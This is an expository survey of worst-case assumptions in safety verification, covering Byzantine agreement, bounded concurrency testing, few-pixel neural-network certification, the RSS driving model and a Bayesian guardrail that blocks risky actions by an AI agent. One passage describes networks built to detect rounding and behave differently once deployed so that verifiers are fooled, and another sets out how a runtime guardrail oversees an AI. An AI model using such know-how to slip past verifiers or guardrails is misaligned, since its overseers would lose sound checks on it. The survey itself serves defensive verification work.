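Verifying a program or a neural network means proving that it behaves correctly in every case from a specified set. If it cannot withstand every combination of faults, engineers often assume a limit on how many occur at once, as Mannor and colleagues did for sequential decisions. Computer scientists used such limits long before Bertsimas and Sim did.

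### Computers that disagree

An aircraft may carry several computers so that it can keep flying if one breaks. But a broken computer may send different readings to the others instead of stopping, which is worse because the working computers then act on different information.

*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) poses a problem about generals who communicate by messenger. A commander orders the lieutenants to attack or retreat, and some of the generals, possibly including the commander, are traitors. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order the commander sent.

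Three generals cannot cope with even one traitor. Suppose lieutenant 1 hears "attack" from the commander, but lieutenant 2 reports hearing "retreat". Lieutenant 1 cannot tell whether lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander sent two different orders, so he has to attack in case the commander is loyal. For the same reason, lieutenant 2 has to retreat if the commander orders a retreat. If the commander is the traitor and sends them different orders, one loyal lieutenant therefore attacks while the other retreats.

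If one of four generals, a commander and three lieutenants, is a traitor, the loyal lieutenants can still agree on an order. Each lieutenant tells the other two which order he received from the commander, then follows the majority of the three versions. If one lieutenant lies, the other two still have two true versions each, so they follow the commander's order. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and compare the same three versions, so they reach the same decision.

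Agreement despite f traitors requires at least 3f + 1 generals. Even approximate agreement, such as on a time of attack to within ten minutes, requires that many. With Lamport and colleagues' method, tolerating more traitors also takes many more messages. Passing on one order takes 9 messages for four generals and one traitor, 156 for seven generals and two traitors, and 3,609 for ten generals and three traitors.

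The proof assumes that the number of traitors is at most the budget f, but those traitors may do anything, including conspire. It also assumes that every message arrives unaltered, that the receiver knows who sent it, and that the receiver notices if a message is missing. If the generals can sign their messages with unforgeable signatures, they can cope with any number of traitors.

Whether the premise is true depends on why computers fail. If each of four computers fails independently with probability 1%, the probability that two or more fail together is about 0.06%. If all four run the same faulty program, they may all fail at once, and adding more copies would not help.

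### Programs with a limited number of interruptions

Many programs consist of several *threads*, which are sequences of instructions that run side by side. The computer can switch between threads at almost any moment, and some bugs appear only if it switches at particular moments. Suppose a bank account holds $100 and two threads each handle a withdrawal of $80. Thread A checks the balance, and the computer then switches to thread B, which also checks the balance and pays out $80. When A resumes, it pays out another $80 without checking the balance again.

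No algorithm can decide for every program with several threads whether such an error is possible, even if every variable is either true or false. Qadeer and Rehof, in *Context-Bounded Model Checking of Concurrent Software* (2005), prove that the problem becomes decidable if the number of switches between threads is limited, even though a thread may run for any length of time between switches. The computing time grows exponentially with the limit but only polynomially with the size of the program.

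They also describe a bug in a real transaction manager that needs four context switches to occur. One thread was removing a finished transaction from a list while a timer thread was removing the same transaction because it had expired. An earlier tool, which could explore only two switches, would have missed it.

*Iterative Context Bounding for Systematic Testing of Multithreaded Programs* (Musuvathi and Qadeer, 2007) limits only the number of *preemptions*, which are switches that interrupt a thread while it could still continue. The bank error needs one preemption, because the switch back to A happens after B has finished. Two threads of 100 steps each can run in about 9 × 10⁵⁸ different orders. If neither thread ever has to wait for the other, at most 477,600 of these contain exactly two preemptions.

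Musuvathi and Qadeer's search tries all orders without preemptions, then all orders with one, and so on. It found 16 bugs in five programs. Three needed no preemption, seven needed one, five needed two and one needed three. The 16 include all seven known bugs that Musuvathi and Qadeer had put into the programs. The other nine were new, but they are weaker evidence that most bugs need few preemptions, because the search looks for such bugs first.

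*Concurrency Testing Using Schedule Bounding* (Thomson, Donaldson and Betts, 2014) tested a larger collection of 52 programs with known bugs. Limits of three or less exposed the bugs in 45 of them (87%), while one program's bug needed at least five preemptions. Switching between threads at random also exposed the bugs in 45 programs, usually faster, but a completed search with a limit of c also proves that any remaining bug needs at least c + 1 preemptions.

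That proof does not cover executions with more preemptions, and real programs have many more. Musuvathi and Qadeer tested a queue shared by two threads in which a single execution could contain 35 preemptions. An engineer who checks a program for up to two preemptions therefore knows that it will exceed this limit in use, unlike an engineer who uses four computers in the belief that at most one will fail at a time. Qadeer and Rehof therefore call their method unsound in general but sound "up to the bound".

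Passing still gives some reason to trust a program. In the test of the queue, executions with up to eight preemptions reached 90% of all possible states, and those with up to eleven reached every state.

### A few pixels changed by any amount

An image classifier is a neural network that scores each possible label and chooses the one with the highest score. Small changes to an image can make it choose a wrong label. A verifier tries to prove that no change from a specified set can cause this error on a particular image.

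Most verifiers let every pixel change a little, for example by up to 2% of the range from black to white, so the uncertainty set is a box. A different set allows at most k pixels to change by any amount and keeps the rest fixed. It suits attacks on a few chosen pixels, or a camera with a few broken sensor cells. If all pixels could change by any amount, the set would contain every possible image, and no useful classifier could pass.

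The limit of k pixels is a budget of the kind Bertsimas and Sim introduced. Dividing each pixel's change by the largest possible change in the same direction gives a share between 0 and 1. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks*, prove that the smallest convex set containing all the permitted images consists of the images whose shares add up to at most k. Bertsimas and Sim's shares uⱼ satisfy the same conditions, with Γ in place of k. The convex set also includes images in which 2k pixels each change by half their maximum, but the worst case for a weighted sum of the pixels still comes from changing the k most harmful pixels.

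Each *neuron* in a network computes such a sum, adding up its inputs with different weights, and many neurons replace a negative total with zero. The verifier calculates the lowest and highest values each neuron could take, layer by layer, until it has bounds on the scores.

In an example from Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, a small network has three inputs between −1 and 1, with nominal values −0.3, 0 and 0.65. One neuron computes 2y₁ − 3y₂ + 7y₃, which is 3.95 at these values. Changing only the first, second or third input can lower the sum by at most 1.4, 3 or 11.55, respectively. The sum can fall to −12 if all three inputs may change (the full box), but only to −10.6 with a budget of two changes. The verifier must prove that the network's output never becomes negative. Its lower bound on the output is −1 for the full box and 0.05 for the budget of two, so the proof succeeds only in the second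 case.

For an image with many pixels, removing the limit of 1 on each share would hardly change the set's volume. But the verifier would then have to allow for the most harmful input taking the whole budget, which lowers the bound on the neuron to −19.15. A set's volume is therefore a poor measure of how conservative the set is.

The whole calculation is still approximate even when the worst case for each sum is exact, because the verifier has to approximate the effect of neurons replacing negative totals with zero. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen tested the method on eight networks with a budget of one pixel. It certified only 230 of the 692 images that an exact method had found robust, and none for four of the networks.

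### Checking trillions of subsets

Verifiers reduce this error by dividing the problem into smaller ones. The obvious division is to check each possible choice of k pixels separately, but a small greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 pixels, and there are

784 × 783 × 782 × 781 × 780 / 120 ≈ 2.4 × 10¹²

ways to choose five of them. At a thousand checks a second, this would take 77 years.

A verifier can instead check larger groups of pixels, chosen so that every set of k pixels lies inside at least one group. Suppose an image has seven pixels and any two may change. There are 21 pairs, but seven groups of three cover them all: 123, 145, 167, 246, 257, 347 and 356. If the label is safe when all three pixels in a group may change, it is also safe when only two of them may change.

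Covering every choice of five pixels out of 784 takes at least 962 groups of 200 pixels, or more than a million groups of 50. Large groups save work only if their proofs succeed, so the verifier splits any group that fails into smaller ones. If a single choice of k pixels still fails, the verifier passes it to a slower, exact solver. *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (2024) introduced CoVerD, a tool that predicts which collection of groups will be quickest to check without first constructing every candidate collection.

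CoVerD originally let every pixel in a group change at once. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen also applied the budget inside each group, so that, for example, only k of a group's 200 pixels may change. This let CoVerD use larger groups and made it 1.2 to 7.1 times as fast on its hardest tests.

*FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) added another way to divide the problem. The tool can specify one of the changed pixels and leave the others open. If it proves that the label stays the same whenever pixel 1 is among the five that change, it has covered 15.5 billion sets of five pixels at once. For each image, it first tries a sample of subproblems to estimate which division will be fastest.

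The table shows their results for 11 networks that classify 784-pixel images. They left out images for which they already knew of a successful attack within the budget, and allowed 30 minutes for each proof on a server with four powerful graphics processors.

| Pixels that may change | Images tried | Images certified | Average time for a successful proof, by network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 940 | 940 (100%) | under 0.1 to 17 seconds |
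| 4 | 849 | 839 (99%) | 0.5 to 135 seconds |
| 5 | 740 | 641 (87%) | 5 to 305 seconds |
| 6 | 646 | 367 (57%) | 54 to 602 seconds |

At five pixels, the strongest earlier tool certified 375 of the 740 images. At six pixels, many images cannot be certified because the networks are not robust on them. Of the 1,058 images the networks classified correctly, 367 had a proof, while an attack on at most six pixels was already known for 412.

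Deng and colleagues tested only three-pixel changes on colour images and on their largest network. They certified four of five colour images in about five minutes each, and eight of nine images for the largest network in about 13 minutes each. That network has 34,688 neurons, which is tiny compared with current AI systems.

If the tool reports success for an image and its solver is sound, changing up to k pixels cannot alter that image's label. The proof does not cover other images or an attack that changes every pixel slightly.

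The proof may also not cover the deployed network. Verifiers prove results about exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, and the rounded result depends on the order of the calculations. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that detect differences in rounding and behave differently once deployed. All the verifiers they tested were vulnerable.

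Faults can also occur inside the network, for example when an attacker with access to a computer's memory flips a few of the bits that store the network's weights. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (Zhang and Huang, 2025) presents a sound method for networks whose weights are stored with low precision. The method either proves that no such attack is possible or finds all the vulnerable weights.

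### Bounding the share of inputs that fail

Some images have no worst-case proof because at least one change, however rare, makes the network misclassify them. A *probabilistic certificate* instead gives an upper bound on the share of changed inputs that the network misclassifies when the changes follow a given probability distribution.

*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) calculates this share by dividing the possible inputs into boxes. The verifier proves some boxes entirely safe and others entirely unsafe, and keeps splitting the rest. Suppose the safe boxes contain 97% of the probability, the unsafe ones 1% and the undecided ones 2%. The probability of failure must then be between 1% and 3%, and further splitting narrows the range. On a test based on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, the method took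 21 seconds on average, compared with 33 minutes for an earlier one.

Calculating the exact share is harder than finding a single failure, because it requires counting every failure. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) shows that this count is among the hardest problems in #P, a class of counting problems, and that exact methods fail even on moderately large networks. Newer tools are therefore designed to narrow the range of possible values more quickly. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, use random samples to locate the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs, then divide the inputs along it.

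Other methods only estimate the share from samples. Ordinary sampling needs millions of trials to measure a failure rate of one in a million. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) reduces this number by working in stages. If one in ten changed images comes close to an error, one in ten of those comes closer still, and so on for six stages, the failure rate is one in a million. Each stage needs only a modest sample. This method can handle larger networks, but if it finds no failure, the result is a statistical estimate rather than a proof.

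A verifier can certify larger changes if it guarantees its results with high confidence instead of certainty. In *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025), accepting at least 99% confidence made the certified changes up to 3.6 times as large.

### Attackers and noise

Making failing inputs rare gives little protection against an attacker, who does not choose inputs at random. If a network misclassifies one changed image in ten million, random noise will almost never produce that image, but an attacker can search for it and use it every time.

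Such inputs may also be close to almost every ordinary input. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) describes networks that learned to tell apart points on two high-dimensional spheres, one inside the other. Even when a network misclassified fewer than one point in ten million, most of the points it classified correctly were close to one it got wrong.

Geometry explains much of this. Suppose a network classifies points on a sphere in 500 dimensions, and all its errors lie in one round patch covering one ten-millionth of the surface. A typical point is about 0.23 radii from the patch, whereas two random points are about 1.4 radii apart. Doubling the distance to the patch would require an error rate below one in a trillion trillion.

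The same objection applies to a budget Γ chosen on the assumption that independent errors cancel out, because an attacker who controlled all the errors would push every one in the harmful direction.

A budget protects against an attacker if something limits how many things the attacker can change. Lamport and colleagues' theorem is useful where taking over each additional computer requires a separate break-in, but not where one stolen password gives access to all of them. Such a limit is often hard to justify for pixels, because someone who can edit an image file can change six pixels as easily as five. A sticker on an object usually changes more pixels than current tools can handle, although Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen note that this is a different problem because the pixels are all in one region.

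Where there is no attacker, requiring safety in every case may be excessive. Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, argue that real inputs come from distributions no attacker has chosen, and that practical networks are unlikely to meet a worst-case standard. They propose requiring correct behaviour with probability at least 1 − ε. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) makes a similar case for training. Networks trained on worst-case changes tend to be too conservative, so it proposes protecting them against most changes, as probabilistic methods in control do.

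Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, assigns worst-case proofs to security and probabilities to reliability in benign conditions. Engineers already judge other safety equipment by its failure rate, such as the probability that an emergency shutdown fails when needed.

The acceptable share then depends on how often people use the network and how serious an error is. A machine that reads ten million digits a day and misreads one in a million makes about ten errors a day. This may be tolerable for sorting letters but not for setting drug doses. Zhao also warns against treating a network's failure rate as that of the whole system, which may have backups or human supervisors.

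The probability is also only as accurate as the description of the noise. *BaB-prob* (2025) checks whether a network keeps its label with at least 95% probability under small random errors from a normal distribution. This may describe electronic noise well, since it changes from one picture to the next, but a scratch on the lens affects the same pixels in every picture. A machine with a small certified failure rate could therefore misread the same digit repeatedly.

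## Assumptions about other drivers and about perception in automated driving

The designers of a self-driving car cannot control how other people drive or what its cameras will have to recognize, so they need to make assumptions about both. The more possibilities those assumptions allow for, the more cautiously the car drives.

### Staying in the parking lot

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) shows that absolute safety is impossible in traffic. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway is surrounded by other cars, and nothing it does can rule out one of them swerving into it. Such situations arise on every motorway with more than two lanes, so a car that had to avoid them would have to stay parked.

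Testing cannot provide the guarantee either. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye, a driving-technology company, estimate that human drivers have about one fatal accident per million hours. They think society will expect machines to be a thousand times safer. Demonstrating that on the road would take about 30 billion miles, and engineers would have to start again after every change to the planning software.

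Their alternative, *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS), is a mathematical version of the legal duty of care. A careful driver allows for reasonable mistakes by others but not for everything they could do. RSS therefore aims to ensure that the car never causes an accident, a weaker goal than never being in one. It turns five rules into formulas: keep a safe distance from the car ahead, do not cut in recklessly, do not insist on the right of way, take care where visibility is limited, and avoid an accident if you can without causing another.

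### A safe following distance

Suppose one car follows another. In the worst case that RSS allows for, the car ahead suddenly brakes as hard as the model assumes it can. The car behind keeps accelerating until it responds, then brakes only as hard as it has promised to. The safe distance is

d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)²/2b − v_f²/2B,

or zero if this is negative. Here vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time, and a is the rear car's greatest acceleration during that time. The rear car then brakes at b or more, and the front car brakes at B or less.

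Suppose both cars travel at 30 m/s (108 km/h), with ρ = 1 s, a = 2 m/s² and b = 4 m/s². The rear car covers 31 m before it responds, reaching 32 m/s, and then another 128 m while braking. If the front car brakes at 8 m/s², it stops after 56 m, so the rear car needs a gap of 159 − 56 = 103 m. If the front car can brake at no more than 6 m/s², it travels 75 m before stopping and the required gap shrinks to 84 m.

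The table also shows how many cars an hour could use one lane if each were 5 m long and kept exactly this distance.

| Hardest braking assumed for the car ahead | Safe distance | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 84 m | 1,210 |
| 8 m/s² | 103 m | 1,000 |
| 12 m/s² | 122 m | 850 |
| No limit | 159 m | 660 |

With no limit on how hard other cars are assumed to brake, a self-driving car must treat every car ahead as if it were already standing still, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say would prevent a normal flow of traffic. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) makes the same point using race cars. If a self-driving car had to assume that any car ahead might brake like a race car, it would always have to keep a following distance based on the best brakes on the road.

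Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues write that a higher B makes the model more "sound". In robust optimization terms, it improves coverage, because more real cars satisfy the assumption.

The proof works by induction. As soon as the gap falls below d, the rear car must make the "proper response", which is to accelerate at no more than a during the response time and then brake at b or more until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Since the gap was safe a moment earlier, this prevents a collision, and the next dangerous situation also begins from a safe gap. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirmed with the theorem prover KeYmaera X that the rules for following another car prevent collisions.

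In RSS, the car calculates a limit on its acceleration for each neighbour separately and obeys the strictest one. RSS does not use a budget like Bertsimas and Sim's, so its guarantee holds even if all the neighbours behave as badly as the model allows at once, for example when a shared cause makes every driver brake. The guarantee can fail if even one driver brakes harder than B.

### When the car ahead stops too fast

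A car that hits something can stop much faster than its brakes allow. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) gives the example of a large boulder that falls onto the road. Suppose the car ahead stops dead, and the follower in the earlier example accelerates before responding and then brakes at only 4 m/s². The follower needs 159 m to stop but has only 103 m, so it crashes at about 21 m/s (76 km/h).

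The follower may still avoid the wreck, because the formula also assumes the worst about how the follower drives. If the follower holds its speed for the first second and then brakes at 8 m/s², it stops after 86 m. A gap of 103 m is then enough, but with a gap of 84 m it hits the wreck at 6 m/s.

RSS has a second layer of protection for when another driver breaks the assumptions. The car predicts what will happen if that driver carries on in the same way, then looks for a way to brake or swerve that avoids the collision without breaking its duties to anyone else. If it finds one, it must use it. Like the globalized robust counterpart, this rule gives some protection outside the uncertainty set, but it sets no fixed limit on the damage, because there may be no free lane to swerve into.

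Koopman and colleagues list other ways the assumptions can fail. Ice can form suddenly, overheated brakes can lose power, and a car ahead can slide backwards down a slope. The car ahead may also change lanes and reveal a much slower vehicle that is already too close.

They also found a flaw in how the formula is used. The original proof assumes that the rear car's guaranteed braking b is weaker than the front car's hardest braking B. An engineer who lowers B below b, perhaps because the vehicle ahead is a heavy lorry, can no longer rely on the formula. Althoff and Lösch give an example in *Can Automated Road Vehicles Harmonize with Traffic Flow*. The front car travels at 20 m/s and brakes at 3 m/s². The rear car, 20 m behind, travels at 30 m/s, responds after one second without accelerating and brakes at 10 m/s².

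The formula requires a gap of only 8 m, because the rear car's calculated stopping point is well behind the front car's. But the cars collide after about two seconds, while both are still moving. The rear car needs a gap of about 24 m. The formula fails when b exceeds B because it compares only where the cars stop. Koopman and colleagues extended it to cover this case.

### Who decides what is foreseeable

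Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted regulators to set values such as B, because these determine what drivers may expect of one another. In April 2022 the engineering association IEEE published IEEE 2846 (2022), a standard that defines, for a set of traffic scenarios, the minimum assumptions about the "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour of other road users that a safety model must consider. RSS's limit on how hard the car ahead brakes is an assumption of this type.

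Developers still have to choose the values. A companion guide, IEEE 3321 (2024), describes how to find values that suit a situation, update them as it develops and validate them. The word "reasonably" leaves room for disagreement. Intel's *Parameter Discussion*, which accompanies its RSS software, suggests 8 m/s² for the hardest braking, a rule of thumb from German driving schools, but notes that modern cars can reach 12 m/s².

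IEEE lists the 2022 standard as active. Its working group has completed an amendment, 2846a-2025, which it describes as pending publication. Neither document covers perception or prediction errors, and neither guarantees the safety of the whole system.

Regulators have set some distances directly, such as the critical distance for automated lane changes in UN Regulation 157. Mattas, Albano and colleagues (2024) point out in *Impact of automated driving regulations on traffic flow* that such rules focus on safety but inevitably affect traffic.

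### Fitting the assumptions to traffic

Intel suggests a response time of 1 s, acceleration of 3.5 m/s² and braking of 4 and 8 m/s². At 30 m/s, these values require a gap of 116 m. German drivers customarily keep a gap in metres equal to half their speed in km/h, which is 54 m at this speed. Intel warns that if the two braking values differ too much, it would be impossible to drive in dense traffic.

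One way to choose more practical values is to fit them to recorded driving. In *AV Safety Metrics*, Elli (2021) used three hours of data on more than 30,000 vehicles on Los Angeles freeways. Elli looked for the values that brought the RSS distance as close as possible to the gaps drivers kept in ordinary traffic, while keeping it at least as large as the gaps in safety-critical events, where a vehicle braked at 4 m/s² or harder.

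Elli then replaced the fitted response time of 1.92 s with 0.5 s, an assumed value for an automated vehicle. Keeping the other values from the earlier example, this would reduce the safe distance at 30 m/s from 148 m to 79 m. The change requires no new assumption about other drivers, and engineers can test the car's response time themselves.

Fitted values for other drivers are harder to trust. Only 0.15% of the cases Elli examined were safety-critical, so the data contain little evidence about emergency stops. *SafeCast* (2025), which predicts how other vehicles will move, estimates their braking limits from recent trajectories to reduce conservatism. But a trajectory shows only how hard a driver has braked so far, which may be much less than the car's brakes allow.

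Althoff and Lösch used recorded traffic to test the common objection that safe automated cars would leave such large gaps that other drivers would keep cutting in. They analysed 2,442 vehicles on a Los Angeles boulevard and 6,101 on a US highway, and calculated how often the gap was too short for a driver who takes two seconds to respond. They then considered automated cars that drove in exactly the same way but responded in 0.3 seconds.

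| Share of gaps that are unsafe | Response time 2 s | Response time 0.3 s |
|---|---|---|
| Boulevard, normal driving | 52% | 3% |
| Highway, normal driving | 61% | 1% |
| Boulevard, just after another car cuts in | 48% | 11% |
| Highway, just after another car cuts in | 79% | 14% |

These figures leave out gaps more than five times the safe distance. They suggest that automated cars could keep a safe distance without disrupting traffic, but this depends on the assumption that both cars brake at 8 m/s². At equal speeds, their braking distances then cancel out, and the follower needs only the distance it covers before responding, 9 m at 30 m/s. If the follower can brake at only 7 m/s², it needs 17 m, and at 4 m/s² it needs 65 m.

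Althoff and Lösch justify assuming equal braking on the grounds that both cars drive on the same dry road and tyres differ little. This is a sensible way to shrink the uncertainty set, because it links two uncertain numbers that appear in the same constraint. However, two cars on the same road can have different grip. Koopman and colleagues describe a car that brakes on a cleared strip of a snowy road while the car behind it, slightly to the side, is on ice.

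They calculated the safe distance between two cars travelling at 25 m/s. It is 727 m if the follower may be on ice while the car ahead has excellent grip, and about 40 m if both cars can brake well. A car that always kept 727 m away would be useless on a dry summer day.

They therefore propose dividing driving conditions into many small categories, each with its own braking limits and its own safety proof. One might cover flat, dry roads and another icy hills. Each proof can be certain, and the remaining uncertainty is whether the car has selected the right category. The car can also switch early, for example to a category for ice before it reaches a bridge in near-freezing weather.

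*VLM-CASE* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes this choice with an AI model that interprets images. Every two seconds, the model uses the front camera's view to label the road as dry, wet or snowy, and to label the weather and the light. These labels determine the assumed grip and visibility, and a separate controller plans the car's movements within the resulting limits. The limits apply to braking and steering together because both use the tyres' grip.

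In simulations under various conditions, Yang and colleagues' controller completed every trial and outperformed two others. But its guarantee depends on the model labeling the road surface correctly. If the model mistakes snow for dry road, the car follows dry-road limits on snow.

### Two sensors and one fog

RSS also requires the positions of the other cars. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose detecting each object with at least two independent systems, and say that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving are then enough to validate the sensing. That is enough because the failure rates of independent systems multiply. If each system fails in one hour out of 32,000, both fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours.

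Weather can cause both systems to fail together. Yang and colleagues note that rain, fog and snow weaken the signals of cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. If 1% of one system's failures coincide with a failure of the other, both fail together about once every 3 million hours, more than 300 times the intended rate.

### Detection rates as intervals

Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, include the sensors' mistakes in the safety calculation. In their example, a car approaches a stationary obstacle and brakes only when a neural network detects it. They do not examine the network's response to changed pixels, as the verifiers in the previous section do, but measure how often it detects the obstacle at each distance. The method has four steps:

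1. Divide the possible distances into bins, for example 5 m wide.
2. For each bin, count how often the network detected the obstacle in recorded images. Then calculate a *Clopper–Pearson interval*, a range that contains the true average detection rate with at least a chosen confidence.
3. Widen each interval, because the network may detect the obstacle more often at the near end of a bin than at the far end. To estimate this difference, fit a smooth S-shaped curve to all the data (*logistic regression*) and measure how much it changes across the bin. Extend the interval by this amount in both directions.
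4. Combine the intervals with a model of how the car moves and brakes. A program then calculates the lowest and highest probability that the car avoids a collision, for any detection rates within the intervals.

Suppose there are ten bins and the engineer wants 95% confidence in the final result. Each interval then needs 99.5% confidence, so that the chances of error add up to at most 5%. If the network detected the obstacle in all 200 images from one bin, the simple estimate of its detection rate at that distance is 100%, and the Clopper–Pearson interval runs from 97% to 100%. If the fitted curve changes by 3 percentage points across the bin, the widened interval runs from 94% to 100%.

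The combined model is a robust Markov decision process with a rectangular uncertainty set, so it allows every bin to have its worst detection rate at once. The engineer can make the model less conservative by choosing the bins well. Narrow bins contain fewer images, so the intervals in step 2 are wider, while wide bins need more widening in step 3.

Cleaveland and colleagues first tested the method with an artificial detector whose true detection rates they knew. It detected the obstacle 92% of the time at 10 m but half the time at 35 m. The car started 50 m from the obstacle, moving at 20 m/s. For every bin width, the calculated range contained the actual probability of safety, although the range was quite broad for wide bins. Without step 3, the range contained the actual probability only for very narrow bins.

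They then used a real detection network, YOLO11, in a driving simulator with a red Toyota Prius as the obstacle. To measure detection rates, they drove towards the Prius 500 times at a steady 6 m/s and collected 181,000 images. In another 500 runs, the braking system was active and the approaching car started 50 m away at 20 m/s. It crashed in 330 of these runs, so the probability of a collision was between 62% and 70%, with 95% confidence.

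The braking system was clearly unsafe, and the test was whether the method would show this in its results. At every bin width, the method's range for the probability of safety contained the whole interval implied by the crashes. The range from an earlier method that used simple estimates of the detection rates never contained the true probability.

These tests show that the ranges are cautious, but not necessarily that they are useful, because a range from 0 to 1 would also pass and would be uninformative. The 500 braking runs also gave a fairly narrow estimate without any model. The advantage of a separate perception model is that engineers can reuse it when they change the braking software, as long as the detection rates stay the same.

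### What the theorem assumes

Cleaveland and colleagues prove that their range contains the true probability of safety with the chosen confidence, provided the widening in step 3 is at least as large for each bin as the true difference between the highest and lowest detection rates. They say this condition largely held in their case studies and leave the theory for future work.

A smooth curve can miss a sudden drop in the detection rate. Suppose a reflection reduces the rate to 40% along half a metre of a 5 m bin, and it is 99% elsewhere in the bin. The average is still 93%, and the fitted curve may hardly change across the bin. The widened interval would then exclude 40%, and the car could be less safe than the calculated minimum. More images would narrow the interval around the average without revealing the drop, unless the engineer also used narrower bins.

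The calculation also treats each image as an independent chance to detect the obstacle. But each simulator run produced about 360 images of the same car, and consecutive images look much alike. The 181,000 images therefore contain less information than the same number of independent images would, so the intervals may be too narrow.

Dependence between misses also matters when the car is driving. Suppose the network misses an obstacle in 10% of images and the car takes ten images before it must brake. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing the obstacle in all ten images is one in ten billion. If the network instead always misses one type of obstacle in ten, its measured detection rate is still 90%, but the chance of missing the obstacle in all ten images is one in ten.

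## A Bayesian guardrail over possible world models

A self-driving car performs one task, and its designers know which accidents they want to prevent. A more general AI system might write software, order chemicals or run a power grid, and nobody could list every way in which it might do harm. *Guaranteed safe AI* is a family of proposals for extending safety proofs to such systems. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe three components:

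- The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings.
- The *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. It may allow a small probability of harm.
- The *verifier* checks the AI or its proposed actions against the specification, using the world model, and produces a proof or an upper bound on the probability of harm.

The AI can remain a black box, because the verifier needs to check only what it proposes to do.

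The world model serves as an uncertainty set. Dalrymple and colleagues want it to include every future effect that matters for safety and, where feasible, to over-approximate these effects conservatively. For example, nobody can predict exactly how a person will react to a message, so the model can contain a set of possible reactions. The verifier then has to show that the message is acceptable for every one of them.

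The world model can also be a collection of rival models with a probability for each. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, use such a collection to build a guardrail, which decides while the AI is running whether to allow each action. They call each model a *theory* and give it a starting probability, its *prior*. After each observation, the guardrail raises the probability of theories that predicted it well and lowers the probability of the others. A theory's updated probability is its *posterior*.

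### Which theories to keep

Suppose an AI that runs a water treatment plant proposes to change a chemical dose. Four theories of how the plant works remain, and each gives a different probability that the change will cause harm.

| Theory | Posterior | Running total | Posterior divided by running total | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 50% | 1 | 0.1% |
| B | 30% | 80% | 0.375 | 0.5% |
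| C | 15% | 95% | 0.158 | 2% |
| D | 5% | 100% | 0.05 | 40% |

The average probability of harm, weighted by the posteriors, is 2.5%. If the operator accepts risks of up to 5%, a guardrail based on this average allows the change. But if theory D is true, the risk is 40%.

Bengio and colleagues' guardrail looks for the worst case among the plausible theories. It ranks the theories from most to least probable and keeps each one whose posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. It refuses the action if any remaining theory gives a probability of harm above the limit.

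With α = 0.2, the guardrail keeps A and B, and the highest probability of harm is 0.5%. With α = 0.1, it also keeps C, which raises the highest probability to 2%, still within the limit. With α = 0.04, it keeps all four theories and blocks the change because of D. A smaller α therefore means a larger set and more caution, whereas Bertsimas and Sim's set grows as Γ increases.

### How small α has to be

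Bengio and colleagues prove that if

α < δ × (prior probability of the true theory),

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory stays in the set at all times. As long as it does, the highest probability of harm in the set is at least as high as the real one.

Suppose the four theories started with equal priors of 25%, and the operator wants 95% confidence, so δ is 0.05. Then α must be below 0.0125. With α this small, the guardrail keeps all four theories in the table and blocks the change.

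The true theory generates the observations, so they tend to raise its posterior, but an improbable run of them can lower it, and the proof has to allow for this. Bengio and colleagues consider 1 divided by this posterior and show that on average it never rises. They compare it to the price of a share that nobody can expect to profit from holding. The chance that such a price ever reaches 20 times its starting value is at most 1 in 20, since otherwise investors could expect to profit by buying the share and waiting for it to reach that price. With probability at least 95%, the true theory's posterior therefore never falls below a twentieth of its prior, which is 1.25% in the example. The running total cannot exceed 100%, so a theory with a posterior of at least α always stays in the set.

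This result holds even if the observations are not independent and the AI's actions influence them. If the observations are independent draws from one distribution, a simpler rule works after enough observations. Under this rule, the guardrail multiplies each theory's posterior by its probability of harm and uses the theory with the highest product. The proof does not show how many observations are enough.

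Bengio and colleagues also derive a weaker bound for the general case by dividing that highest product by the product of δ and the true theory's prior. For the water plant, theory D has the highest product, 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02, so the bound is 0.02/0.0125 = 1.6. This bound is vacuous because a probability can't exceed 1.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a simulated gambling machine with ten arms. A hidden list of ten zeros and ones determines each arm's average payment, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible lists, or theories, all equally likely at the start. Payments vary randomly around the arm's average with a standard deviation of 1. The AI knows how each arm's average depends on the hidden list, and it prefers arms that it expects to pay well. But if a payment exceeds a threshold, the machine explodes and the episode ends, so the arms that pay best are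 also the most dangerous. An episode also ends after 25 steps or if the guardrail refuses every arm.

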